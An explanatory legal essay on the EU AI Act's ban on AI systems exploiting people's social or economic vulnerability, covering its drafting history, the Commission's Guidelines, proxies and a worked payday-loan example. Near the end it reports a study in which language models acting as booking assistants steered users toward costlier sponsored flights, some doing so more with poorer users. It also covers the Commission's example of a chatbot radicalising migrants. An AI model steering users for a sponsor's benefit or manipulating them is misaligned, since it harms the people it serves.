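# The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting people's social or economic vulnerability

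## What the ban says and how social and economic situation came into it

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit the vulnerability of people in a difficult social or economic situation and so lead them into serious harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include the example of an algorithm that targets people who live in low-income postcodes and are in a dire financial situation with advertisements for predatory financial products.

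The ban, in Article 5(1)(b) of the Act, protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or "a specific social or economic situation". The first draft, in 2021, covered only age and disability. Negotiators added the third ground later, and the Act does not define it. Lawyers and regulators therefore rely on the Commission's Guidelines, although these do not bind courts.

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts AI by risk. The lowest tier carries no obligations, and the second carries only transparency duties. The next tier up is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a long list of requirements. The top tier is the practices listed in Article 5, which have been unlawful since 2 February 2025.

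Once a practice in that top tier meets the terms of the ban, no safety file or certificate can make it lawful. García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, describes this as a presumption of law that nobody can rebut. The legislature weighed the risks in advance, so a company cannot reopen the question by showing that its system also does some good. A company can still dispute whether its conduct meets the terms of the ban, and the Commission expects authorities to examine that case by case.

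Article 5 names no addressee. It bans certain acts, and so it binds whoever carries them out. The Act recognises several kinds of business in the supply chain, importers and distributors among them, but the European Commission concentrates on two:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, which means that it takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it does so.

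In the loan example, the software company that sells the targeting system is the provider, and the lender that runs it is the deployer. A lender that builds its own system is both. The lender's marketing staff are not themselves deployers, and neither is someone who uses AI for personal purposes. The ban also applies to providers and deployers based outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it.

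A deployer that puts a system to a prohibited use breaks the law even if the provider's terms forbid that use. The Commission would divide responsibility between the two according to who is best placed to prevent the harm, which is sensible but vague. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an Italian summary, reports that for general-purpose systems, which customers can use for many purposes, the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards and restrict foreseeable prohibited uses, and expects deployers not to bypass these measures.

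### The four conditions

Article 5(1)(b) is one long sentence. The European Commission breaks it into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability, meaning that it objectively makes use of a weakness that people have because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation, in a way that harms them or others.
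3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means a substantial influence on what a person does, beyond lawful persuasion.
4. The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which means a serious physical, psychological, financial or economic effect on that person or someone else.

The first condition is easy to meet. A system reaches the market when a company first supplies it commercially in the EU, whether for money or free of charge, and providing access through the cloud is enough. Putting a system into service includes building one in-house for one's own use. "Use" covers the rest of the system's life after either step, including misuse.

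The Commission requires a plausible causal link between each of the other three conditions and the next. Suppose a lender's system finds people who are behind on their rent and offers them a loan at a very high interest rate. The system must exploit their hardship, this must substantially influence them to borrow, and the borrowing must harm them or be reasonably likely to. If a borrower could have managed the loan but then could not repay it because of an illness that neither the provider nor the deployer could have foreseen, the causal link between the borrowing and the harm is missing.

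The neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only to subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, in point (b), is broader in this respect because it requires neither the techniques nor the impairment. The Commission explains that the listed vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to decide and to protect themselves. As the ban is worded, an advertisement could therefore be accurate and open about its purpose and still form part of a prohibited practice.

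Point (b) mentions harm only to "that person or another person", whereas point (a) also mentions groups. The Commission would read point (b) as covering wider harm to a group too, based on Recital 29.

A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, explains that recitals are not binding on their own. Authorities and courts still use them to interpret the articles. Recital 29 contains the legislature's only examples of the third ground, a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page describes this as a situation likely to make people more vulnerable to exploitation, and its two examples are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities.

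The words "such as" introduce these examples, so the list is open. Extreme poverty is an economic condition, but a member of a religious minority may be well off, so "social" must refer to something other than money. In the Guidelines, the Commission reads the phrase as covering a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group.

Under the same recital, a provider or deployer need not have intended to cause significant harm, provided that the harm results from the exploitative practice. This outcome was not obvious in 2021, when the ban in the first draft depended on purpose.

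### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's proposal for the Act, dated 21 April 2021, already contained a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but it was much narrower than the ban in the final Act. In the wording García Majado quotes, it applied to systems that exploited a specific group's weaknesses due to age or physical or mental disability "in order to materially distort" the behaviour of someone in that group. The harm had to be physical or psychological.

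This text did not cover a ruinous loan to a poor but healthy adult of working age, because it did not list poverty as a vulnerability or count financial loss as a harm. An authority might have argued that crushing debt causes psychological harm, but the case would still have failed because poverty was not listed. The words "in order to" were another obstacle because they referred to the purpose behind the system. A lender could have answered that its algorithm had merely learned which people respond to which advertisements.

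The Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states negotiate legislation, took the first step towards covering that adult. On 29 November 2021 its presidency, then held by Slovenia, sent the national delegations a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The compromise extended the exploitation ban to people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, which removed the most basic obstacle to covering the poor adult with the ruinous loan. A week later, in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) found "lights and shadows" in the presidency's changes as a whole.

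García Majado credits the European Parliament, rather than the Council, with most of the amendments that tightened Article 5. That is fair for the article as a whole. For example, the bans on emotion recognition and untargeted scraping of faces came from Parliament. But the governments in the Council were the first to propose adding social and economic situation.

Parliament adopted its own version on 14 June 2023. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the Act's terms for manipulation, reproduces wording that matches it. Parliament's version protected "a person or a specific group of persons", so an individual's vulnerability was enough. It kept social or economic situation and listed it alongside a person's or group's "known or predicted personality traits". It introduced these characteristics with "including", so other vulnerabilities could also count.

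Including personality traits would have widened the ban considerably. The ban could have covered a system that inferred from someone's browsing that they were impulsive and timed its loan offers accordingly, regardless of that person's income. The word "predicted" would have extended the ban to traits that a system had guessed and nobody had disclosed.

Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July 2024. The final point (b) protects individuals as well as groups, as Parliament's version did, but it drops personality traits and the open list. The vulnerability must now be "due to" age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the European Commission concludes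 that the vulnerabilities of other groups lie outside point (b). An impulsive person on a good salary would have to rely on point (a), which applies only if the system uses a manipulative or deceptive technique.

Two other changes from the 2021 proposal matter just as much for poor borrowers. The final Act replaced "in order to" with "with the objective, or the effect", so an authority can now rely on a system's effect on people without proving intent. It also replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm". This includes financial loss, as Recital 29 confirms by mentioning financial interests, but the harm must now be significant, which the 2021 wording did not require. The ban can therefore cover a loan that ruins the borrower, but may well not cover one that is merely expensive.

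The scope of the third ground is debatable. García Majado suggests that the wider wording now seems meant to cover any reason for discrimination, citing Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The recital's mention of ethnic and religious minorities gives that reading some support. But point (b) leaves out grounds that Article 21 lists, such as sex and sexual orientation, so the Commission's narrower reading fits the text better.

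### The status of the Guidelines

The Guidelines are a single document with two dates. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. It had approved the content but not formally adopted the document, because adoption had to wait for translation into all the official EU languages, as heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported. The Commission formally adopted the Guidelines in July 2025. The *Prohibited practices* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, gives 29 July as the date from which every language version was available.

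The Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding. Article 96 of the Act instructs the Commission to write guidelines on how the bans work in practice, but gives it no power to change the law or settle its meaning. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges. A question about point (b) would typically reach that court from a national one, for instance when a company contests a fine and the national judges ask what "specific social or economic situation" means. The Court could adopt the Commission's reading or reject the loan example.

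In the meantime, the European Commission asks the national authorities that enforce the Act to draw on the Guidelines, so that similar cases have similar outcomes across the EU. It wrote the Guidelines partly for these authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur bases its own overview of the bans on the Guidelines.

The Commission says that authorities should interpret the Article 5 bans narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. But for children, disabled people and those in social or economic disadvantage, it recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and a potential for significant harm. Lenders and debt charities would therefore both find support for their positions in the Commission's advice.

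The Commission has promised to review the Guidelines regularly. In June 2026, its page *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) still listed no revised version.

The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, later added two bans to Article 5. They cover AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. Although they are numbered (ba) and (bb), directly after point (b), they do not concern the exploitation of hardship. The wording of point (b) is unchanged in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law. Recital 29 is also unchanged, according to *Recital 29*, a reference page checked against the consolidated Act.

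The Omnibus spells out when a provider is responsible under the two new bans. Selling a system is unlawful only if it is intended to produce such material, or if that is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Point (b) has no equivalent rule, so a company that sells advertising software to lenders has only the ban's general wording and the Commission's non-binding advice about who is best placed to prevent harm.

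## Who counts as being in a "specific social or economic situation"

The European Commission reads "specific" as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, and rejects the other natural reading, a circumstance unique to one individual (paragraph 109 of the February 2025 text of the Guidelines). Refugees have a legal status, and people in extreme poverty form an economic group. Someone with severe but purely personal troubles does not meet either criterion.

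The Commission reads "vulnerabilities" much more broadly, to include cognitive, emotional, physical and other kinds of susceptibility that can affect people's decisions or behaviour. But it takes "due to" to mean that the susceptibility must result from belonging to one of the listed groups. An authority therefore has to establish both that a person belongs to the group and that the susceptibility results from belonging to it. Suppose a man living on welfare benefits compulsively collects watches. A system that exploits this compulsion does not exploit a susceptibility due to his poverty, but a system that offers him expensive credit three days before his next benefit payment does.

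The Guidelines contain no income threshold. Recital 29 gives extreme poverty as an example, but the Commission's examples also include people who are less poor, such as "lower income consumers" whom insurers use AI to charge more for the same cover. Oxford University Press' *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a blog post that predates the Guidelines, also favours including people on lower incomes, along with migrants, LGBTIA+ people, and political, linguistic and racial minorities. The Commission has since confirmed that migrants and refugees can qualify, because they often lack a stable legal status and a secure livelihood.

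The same post lists people the wording seems to leave out: victims of gender-based violence, employees, patients without a disability, gamblers, and people addicted to social media. On the Commission's reading, most of them would have to belong to a protected group for some other reason. A gambler with unpayable debts could qualify because of the debts, but gambling alone would not be enough.

### Temporary hardship

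Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, complained that Article 5 left it unclear whether temporary situations such as unemployment, recent migration or a short financial crisis could count. The European Commission has since said that the third ground mainly concerns relatively stable, long-term characteristics, but that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status "may also be covered". The word "may" leaves the decision to the authority handling the case, and the Commission sets no minimum duration.

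Loneliness and "grievances" do not count, because any person may experience them. "Grievances" fits oddly beside loneliness, and the drafters may have meant grief. On either reading, bereavement alone does not qualify a recently widowed person, who would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a).

The Commission's reason for excluding loneliness is not very convincing on its own, since anyone can lose a job or fall into debt too. The Commission gives a better reason when it adds that loneliness is not specific "from a socio-economic perspective". Unemployment and debt are economic conditions that an authority can usually verify from records, while loneliness occurs at every level of income and status.

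### Proxies

A system can target poor people without a record of their income by using proxies, which are data that correlate with a characteristic and stand in for it. The European Commission accepts that targeting by proxy can amount to targeting the group, and gives the example of postcodes that "closely correlate" with a protected characteristic. It also asks authorities to watch for proxies linked to ethnicity, nationality or religion, because a system that exploits data about poverty may affect ethnic minorities most.

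By contrast, the Commission excludes systems that target consumers based on wide-ranging variables such as the brand and model of their phone, the size of their city, and how much and where they travel. It says these variables may reflect people's economic situation in general but are "not determinative" of who is in a specific one.

That cannot be the whole test, because some well-off people live in poor districts, so a postcode is not determinative either. In the Commission's loan example, the people targeted live in low-income postcodes and are also in a dire financial situation, so the postcode alone does not identify them. The two lists seem to differ in how closely the data match the boundaries of a vulnerable group. If so, neither list is fixed, because a postcode that covers both villas and social housing would be a poor proxy, and a phone model available only through a scheme for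 welfare recipients would be a very good one.

A harder case is a model that combines many weak signals, because together they can identify hardship quite accurately even if each reveals little. Suppose one adult in ten is over-indebted, and a certain cheap phone is twice as common among over-indebted people as among everyone else. Owning the phone then doubles the odds that someone is over-indebted from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%. Five independent signals of the same strength raise the odds to 32:9, a probability of 78%. Real signals overlap, so a model would need more of them to reach that probability.

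The Guidelines do not address this case. Taken literally, the exclusion protects such a model, because each input resembles the phone or the travel habits. But the Commission's reason for the exclusion no longer applies once the combined score does identify people in hardship. Article 5(1)(b) also covers systems that exploit a vulnerability, whatever their inputs. It is therefore more persuasive to assess the model by whom it selects. An authority could compare the rate of over-indebtedness among people who received a loan offer with the rate in the wider population.

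The company may not know what its model has learned. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (2023) points out that data contain no single marker of vulnerability, so a model has to infer it from other features. A model not built to infer vulnerability may still form latent features (internal patterns that represent a vulnerability) and use them to reach its goal. For a lender's model, the goal might simply be more completed applications.

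A lender could also make a weak argument from the drafting history that the ban excludes inferred hardship. Parliament's wording, as reproduced in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, can be read as covering "known or predicted" poverty as well as personality traits, and the final text omits "known or predicted". But the final text does not require the hardship to be "known" either. It requires a real vulnerability, however the system detected it. A financially comfortable retiree whom a model wrongly classes as destitute does not meet that requirement, because that person has no economic vulnerability to exploit.

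### Four hard cases

**A well-paid worker who is deeply in debt.** An engineer earns twice the average salary but can no longer keep up with the payments on several loans. The engineer probably qualifies, because the Act refers to an economic situation, not to low income, and the European Commission's Guidelines mention over-indebtedness by name. The Commission's general explanation fits less well, because it describes disadvantaged people as having fewer resources and lower digital literacy. A large mortgage that the engineer could comfortably repay should not count, but the Guidelines don't define over-indebtedness or specify where ordinary borrowing ends.

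A wealthy member of an ethnic minority can belong to a protected group, because Recital 29 mentions ethnic minorities without any condition about money. But the person's susceptibility must still come from belonging to that group. If a system offers a rich surgeon from a minority a bad investment merely because the surgeon has spare cash, that condition isn't met. It is met if the system selects people by ethnicity and uses their fear of racist attacks to sell them ruinously expensive security contracts.

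It is less clear whether an authority has to prove that the surgeon is susceptible or can presume it. The European Commission writes that people in the protected groups "in principle" have less capacity to recognise or resist exploitation. That wording favours a presumption but leaves open whether a company could rebut it by pointing to the surgeon's education and wealth. Discrimination law may offer a separate remedy.

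**A newly dismissed employee with savings.** Temporary unemployment may count, but the case is weaker if the person has enough savings to live on for a year. Recital 29 refers to a situation likely to make people more vulnerable to exploitation, and this person does not urgently need a payday loan. Much depends on the product being sold. A worthless retraining course that promises a quick return to work would exploit the job loss itself, and savings would only make the person a more attractive target. The Guidelines do not say whether savings affect who qualifies under the third ground, or whether someone still working out a notice period already qualifies.

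A lonely pensioner on an average income gets little help from the third ground, because the income is ordinary and the European Commission excludes loneliness. The pensioner may qualify because of age instead. The Commission says that older people may have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with complex technology, and that sellers may exploit their isolation to make manipulative marketing more effective. Loneliness can therefore add to the vulnerability of someone who already qualifies because of age. But the Commission says only that older people "might" have these difficulties, and it sets no age at which protection begins, so a mentally sharp 67-year-old may have only point (a) to rely on.

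### The older list in consumer law

Lawyers looking for guidance outside the Act usually turn to the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). Article 5(3) of the directive protects consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on them. A court then judges the practice by its likely effect on the average member of that group rather than on the average consumer.

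Both lists include age, and they overlap on disability, but the UCPD's list covers credulity and not poverty, while the AI Act's does the reverse. A shrewd person in extreme poverty therefore fits only the Act's list, though the UCPD's general rules against misleading and aggressive selling still protect that person as a consumer.

Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, doubts that authorities can directly apply the UCPD's test to AI. A system can tailor an offer so closely to one person that the "average member" of any group becomes an abstraction. It can also act on several weaknesses at once, such as an older consumer's cognitive impairment and inexperience with digital services. The Act's wording partly supports this objection because it protects "a natural person" as well as a specific group. The Commission's focus on groups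 determines who qualifies, but authorities can still consider how the system treated a particular person.

Consumer law may soon move closer to the Act. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), dated 11 November 2026, would replace the UCPD with a directly applicable regulation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new list would consist of disability, age, credulity, and "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The last item could include a bereavement or a sudden dismissal, and the consumer would not need to belong to a group. But it is stricter than point (b), which does not require impaired judgment. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

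### How far vulnerability extends

An older disagreement about what vulnerability is underlies these lists. The legal theorist Martha Fineman holds that everyone is vulnerable because having a body always exposes people to injury and misfortune, a risk that societies can reduce but not eliminate. On this view, the law cannot confine vulnerability to a list of exceptional cases. Fineman also accepts that the degree of vulnerability varies with social and political conditions.

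The bioethicist Florencia Luna instead describes vulnerability as layers rather than a label attached to certain people. A layer may be a lack of knowledge, a violation of rights or a temporary situation. A recent migrant who has little money and speaks the local language poorly has at least three layers, and a language course might remove only one. Malgieri and Niklas (2020) support this approach for EU data protection law and see it as a way to avoid choosing between treating everyone as vulnerable and protecting only particular groups.

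The AI Act takes no single approach to vulnerability. Dadà, in *Vulnerability. Some Remarks on the Role of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, distinguishes a categorising approach, which sorts people into groups, from a situational one. Point (b) mostly categorises. Article 7(2)(h), which tells the Commission what to consider when it updates the list of high-risk systems, is much more situational. It refers to imbalances of power and to people in a "vulnerable position" in relation to the deployer because of their status, knowledge or economic circumstances, among other things. The Oxford University Press post suggests that the two provisions differ because a prohibition needs a clear and foreseeable list, whereas Article 7 only instructs a regulator. The post adds that "social or economic situation" is neither clear nor foreseeable.

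Rebrean and Malgieri (2025), in *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*, consider the Act's references to vulnerability fragmented and ambiguous. They draw on vulnerability theory to propose a layered framework for interpreting the concept consistently across the Act. According to Leiden University's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025), this framework could guide the application of the bans, the requirements for high-risk systems, and enforcement. Point (b) leaves some room for a layered approach, since the Commission accepts that vulnerabilities can accumulate and that a combination may aggravate the harm. But at least one of them has to come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

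Bello y Villarino finds it unclear whether the three grounds are exhaustive, and argues that the ban could protect people whose vulnerability arises at a given moment from a mix of personality traits, past addictions and cognitive differences. One of his examples is a system that records the anniversaries of relatives' deaths to sell services on those days. The Act's text weighs against his reading. The words "such as" in Recital 29 make the list of social and economic situations open-ended, but not the list of grounds, and the legislature dropped personality traits from the final version.

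### Is talking to an AI system a social situation?

Galli and Novelli propose the most ambitious reading of the third ground. They argue that the Act overlooks a vulnerability that can develop in anyone through interaction with an AI system. Its extent depends on the system's design: its purpose, setting, autonomy, way of communicating, and appearance. For example, someone who confides in a therapy chatbot may become emotionally dependent on it even if they were neither poor nor ill when they began.

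Galli and Novelli draw on social science to fit this into the Act. The psychologists Michael Argyle, Adrian Furnham and Jean Ann Graham described social situations by features such as goals, rules, roles, sequences of behaviour, settings and language. Galli and Novelli find much the same features in conversations with AI. The system acts as an adviser or companion, the user becomes a learner or a dependant, and the interface is the setting. They conclude that "specific social situation" is flexible enough to include the interaction itself. Providers and deployers would then have to assess how their designs make users vulnerable, and might have to monitor the effects.

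The Commission's later Guidelines are strong evidence against treating chatbot use as a "specific social or economic situation". Using a chatbot is neither a legal status nor membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. The Commission also excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, and the same reasoning applies to chatbot use. The broader reading has some support, because the Act does not define the phrase and the recital's examples are open-ended. It would also protect a lonely pensioner, at least while the pensioner is using a companion chatbot.

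The structure of Article 5 supports the same conclusion. If every interaction with AI were a specific social situation, every user would be in a protected group, and the express references to age and disability would add almost nothing. Point (b) would also make point (a) largely redundant, because only point (a) requires a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Galli and Novelli could correctly answer that an authority would still have to prove exploitation, material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the word "specific" would still add very little. The Court of Justice could adopt their reading, since the Guidelines do not bind it, but it would have to overcome the textual arguments as well as the Commission's interpretation.

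Transformative Private Law's *Vulnerability* raises a more general objection to such readings. If everyone is vulnerable in some way, the concept no longer helps a court or regulator decide who needs special protection, or why. The essay would keep the concept as a useful criticism of consumer law's narrow focus on missing information and unequal bargaining power, but it objects to using vulnerability on its own as a test for identifying protected groups.

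The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) warns that because financial and social circumstances change, a company that wants to avoid targeting vulnerable people may collect or infer more sensitive data to identify them. The paper concerns the planned Digital Fairness Act, but a lender trying to comply with point (b) faces a similar problem. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the proposed Act's rules on personalised advertising and pricing expressly spare traders from processing extra personal data for this purpose, but point (b) contains no such assurance. The more temporary the situations point (b) covers, the more closely a cautious lender would have to monitor its customers.

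## When using someone's hardship becomes prohibited exploitation

Whether a lender breaks the ban depends on how its AI system uses information about a customer's hardship, not on the lender merely learning of it. In an invented example, a household lives on €900 a month and is behind on its rent. A lender's system identifies the household and shows it an advertisement for a €400 loan with a fee of €80 a month. The household borrows, cannot repay the €400 when it falls due, and rolls the loan over five times. After six months it has paid €480 in fees and still owes the original €400.

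### The loan, condition by condition

The system exploits the household's hardship because it selects people for being behind on rent, and the advertisement works better on people who urgently need money. In its loan example, the European Commission attributes this susceptibility to "possible despair".

The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) to interpret material distortion. Under the UCPD, an authority need not prove that a practice changed anyone's decision, only that it was likely to. The benchmark is again the average member of the targeted group, here people behind on rent, and no fixed percentage of them has to respond. Where personalised offers make that average useless, the Commission would let the authority look at the individual household instead.

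The Court of Justice considered loans and cognitive bias in *Compass Banca*, a UCPD case decided on 14 November 2024. An Italian bank offered consumers a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. The Italian consumer authority worried about framing, the effect of an offer's presentation on people's choices. It asked for a seven-day gap between the two contracts and found the practice aggressive when the bank did not comply.

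According to IPPT's case summary *CJEU*, the Court accepted that cognitive biases can affect the average consumer, but held that not every risk of bias materially distorts behaviour. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that the joint offer was not aggressive in itself, because it involved no harassment, coercion or undue influence. It could still be misleading, depending on the circumstances. Hinrichs and De Hert's *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025) calls the judgment a "cautious update" of the average-consumer benchmark.

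Both sides in the loan case could use this judgment. An authority need not assume that a household facing eviction calmly compares interest rates. But it needs evidence that this advertisement was likely to change what the household did, not just the general observation that desperate people make hasty choices.

The lender's best argument is that the household needed €400 and would have taken the same loan anyway, so the system changed little. This argument fails if the household would otherwise have agreed a payment plan with its landlord. It may also be weaker under Article 5(1)(b) than under the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), because only point (a) expressly requires that the person make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission attaches no importance to this difference in wording, but a court could.

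Whether the harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration, reversibility and cumulative effect, and on how vulnerable the person is. The Commission sets no minimum sum. The €480 in fees is more than half of this household's monthly income, but only 8% of the income of someone who earns €6,000 a month. A single €80 fee might not be significant harm. The case is much stronger after six months of fees with no reduction in the debt, or if the fees lead to an eviction.

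The causal link between the borrowing and the harm is fairly easy to show here. At the end of the first month the household owes €480, including the fee, out of an income of €900, so the lender could have foreseen that the household would be unable to repay. The Commission also asks whether the lender took measures to prevent the harm. A cap on rollovers would count in the lender's favour, as would checking whether applicants can afford the loan and acting on the result.

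### Changing one fact at a time

If the lender shows the same advertisement to everyone, its system no longer uses anyone's hardship. Poor households may still borrow and lose the same €480, but the ban probably does not apply. Similarly, the European Commission reasons that software disabled people cannot use does not exploit them, because it does not target their disability. The answer changes if everyone sees the advertisement but a chatbot then presses harder on applicants who mention rent arrears.

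Suppose instead that the system targets people in arrears, but the loan costs only €4 a month. Six months would cost €24, which is hardly significant harm. The system probably doesn't exploit them either, because the Commission's definition of exploitation already includes harm. But a low price is not a complete defence, since even a cheap loan can harm a household that cannot repay its existing debts.

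The Commission expressly allows banks to use a client's social or economic situation as an input to AI systems for mortgages and loans, on two conditions. The bank must comply with EU law on financial services, consumer protection, data protection and discrimination. The system must also be designed to protect and support vulnerable clients, and must benefit them. A system that detects missed payments and offers a payment holiday would qualify. One that uses low income only to set an ordinary interest rate does not clearly qualify, but it is prohibited only if it meets all four conditions of the ban.

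An authority can also act before anyone has borrowed, because the ban covers harm that is "reasonably likely". The lender's own forecasts could be the best evidence. If its business plan is based on a typical customer rolling the loan over five times, the lender would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Without such forecasts, the authority would have to rely on scientific knowledge, tests of the system or experience with similar products.

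Now suppose the lender set the system to maximise completed applications, and nobody programmed it to look for hardship. The system learned from clicks alone that people with certain browsing habits respond, and those people turn out to be behind on their rent. Whether this is exploitation depends on whether the ban requires someone to know about the hardship.

### Does exploitation require knowledge?

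The Act does not directly address whether exploiting a vulnerability requires knowing about it. It does not require intent to distort behaviour or cause harm, but a lender can still argue that the word "exploits" implies some knowledge of the vulnerability.

Galli and Novelli identify two possible meanings of exploitation. Under the first, a system exploits people only if it has and uses information about their vulnerable state, whether someone supplied that information or the system learned it. Their example is an advertising platform that detects a user's financial trouble and bombards that user with offers of high-interest payday loans. Under the second, harm to a vulnerable person is enough, even if the system makes no use of the vulnerability. Their example is a healthcare system that recommends expensive treatments without considering what patients can afford, so that poorer patients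 go into debt or forgo care.

Galli and Novelli leave the choice open, but another part of their analysis supports the information-based meaning. They contrast exploitation with harm that is a side effect of how a system works. Article 9 of the Act deals with such side effects by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider the likely impact on vulnerable groups. If every serious side effect counted as exploitation, many of these systems would be illegal, and providers would have few such effects left to manage under Article 9.

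Under the information-based meaning of "exploit", the system that learned from clicks exploits hardship because it uses a proxy for rent arrears to choose whom to target. This holds even if nobody at the lender has that information, because the system contains it.

The European Commission is less consistent. It defines exploitation as "objectively" making use of a vulnerability, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Yet it also says that a system with an inadvertent bias from its training data should not "automatically" count as exploiting the disadvantaged people it affects most. It contrasts such a system with those that target people deliberately or through closely correlated proxies. The click-trained system is more like proxy targeting, because the recipients' hardship is why the advertisements work. A better example of inadvertent bias is a credit model that wrongly rejects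 poor applicants because it learned from too few of them.

According to the Commission, providers and deployers also exploit people if they know that their system unlawfully discriminates against people in a specific social or economic situation, know that significant harm is likely, and take no appropriate corrective measures. This could apply to a lender that does nothing after an analyst tells it that most of its borrowers are in arrears and keep rolling over their loans.

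The lender could object that targeting poor people is not itself unlawful discrimination, since the Commission says only that social and economic situation "intersects" with grounds such as race and ethnic origin. The objection would matter if knowledge were the only basis for finding exploitation, but the Commission presents it as an additional one. Knowledge is also an awkward basis, because a hospital that keeps using software after learning that it drives poor patients into debt is at fault, even though the software makes no use of their poverty.

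The most convincing reading of the ban is that a system exploits hardship when it uses information about hardship to influence people, even if no person knows it does so. If the ban always required a person to know this, lenders would benefit from not examining their own systems. A careful lender would still have some protection, because the Commission considers foreseeability and preventive measures when it assesses the system's link to the harm.

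### When the ban on manipulation applies instead

Some practices seem to fit both point (a), which concerns the technique, and point (b), which concerns the person's vulnerability. For these, the European Commission tells authorities to look at the dominant aspect. Point (a) takes precedence if the technique works regardless of people's particular vulnerabilities, and point (b) applies if the system targets a protected group or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities.

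Suppose the lender's chatbot falsely tells every visitor that the monthly fee is refundable. Point (a) covers this case, although an authority should still consider the greater harm to poor borrowers. If the chatbot makes the false claim only to people in arrears, point (b) applies, and the authority does not have to prove that the claim appreciably impaired these people's ability to make an informed decision. Neither point contains a rule of precedence, so a court could accept a case under either one if the facts meet its conditions.

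The Commission describes lawful persuasion as being open about its aims, giving accurate information and not exploiting vulnerabilities. A lender that selects people because they are desperate is therefore not protected just because it discloses every fee.

### Dearer insurance and the extremist chatbot

In two of the European Commission's other examples, it is less clear how these conditions apply. One is using AI to charge lower-income consumers more for the same insurance cover. The Commission describes the harm as a heavy financial burden that leaves people exposed to shocks, but it does not identify any behaviour that the higher price distorts.

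Point (b) requires the distorted behaviour to cause the harm. If a customer buys the same policy as before and pays €200 more, the loss comes from the price, not from a change in behaviour. The case for a breach is stronger if the higher price makes a family cancel its cover and a fire then ruins them. But people often buy less when prices rise, so an authority would have to explain why cancelling amounts to distortion. The case is stronger still if the system finds customers who are too short of money to risk a gap in cover and rushes them into renewing. The Commission uses the insurance example in its discussion of significant harm, and it illustrates that condition better than the whole ban.

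The other example is a chatbot that talks with all kinds of users, identifies the discontent of those who are migrants, and pushes them towards extremist views and violence against people in the country where they live. No sale is involved, and the provider may never have intended this. Point (b) covers harm to "another person", so the victims may be people who have never used the chatbot.

This example fits the conditions better than the insurance one, but two difficulties remain. Point (b) refers to behaviour, so an authority has a stronger case if a user starts to plan an attack than if the user only adopts an extreme opinion. The authority must also show that the chatbot made use of the migrants' insecure situation. If it radicalises any angry user in the same way, point (a) is the better fit.

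### Experiments with AI systems

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems treat apparently poorer users differently. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models, acting as flight-booking assistants, to favour sponsored airlines but did not require it. The models chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Details such as the user's occupation suggested wealth or disadvantage, and the researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and user status.

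On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of apparently well-off users and 48.6% of apparently poorer ones, which is the opposite of exploiting poorer users. But even when users could afford neither flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 31.5% of the time on average. In another test, users asked for a specific airline that was not a sponsor. When Llama-4 Maverick reasoned step by step, it brought up a sponsored alternative with 53% of poorer users and 31% of better-off ones.

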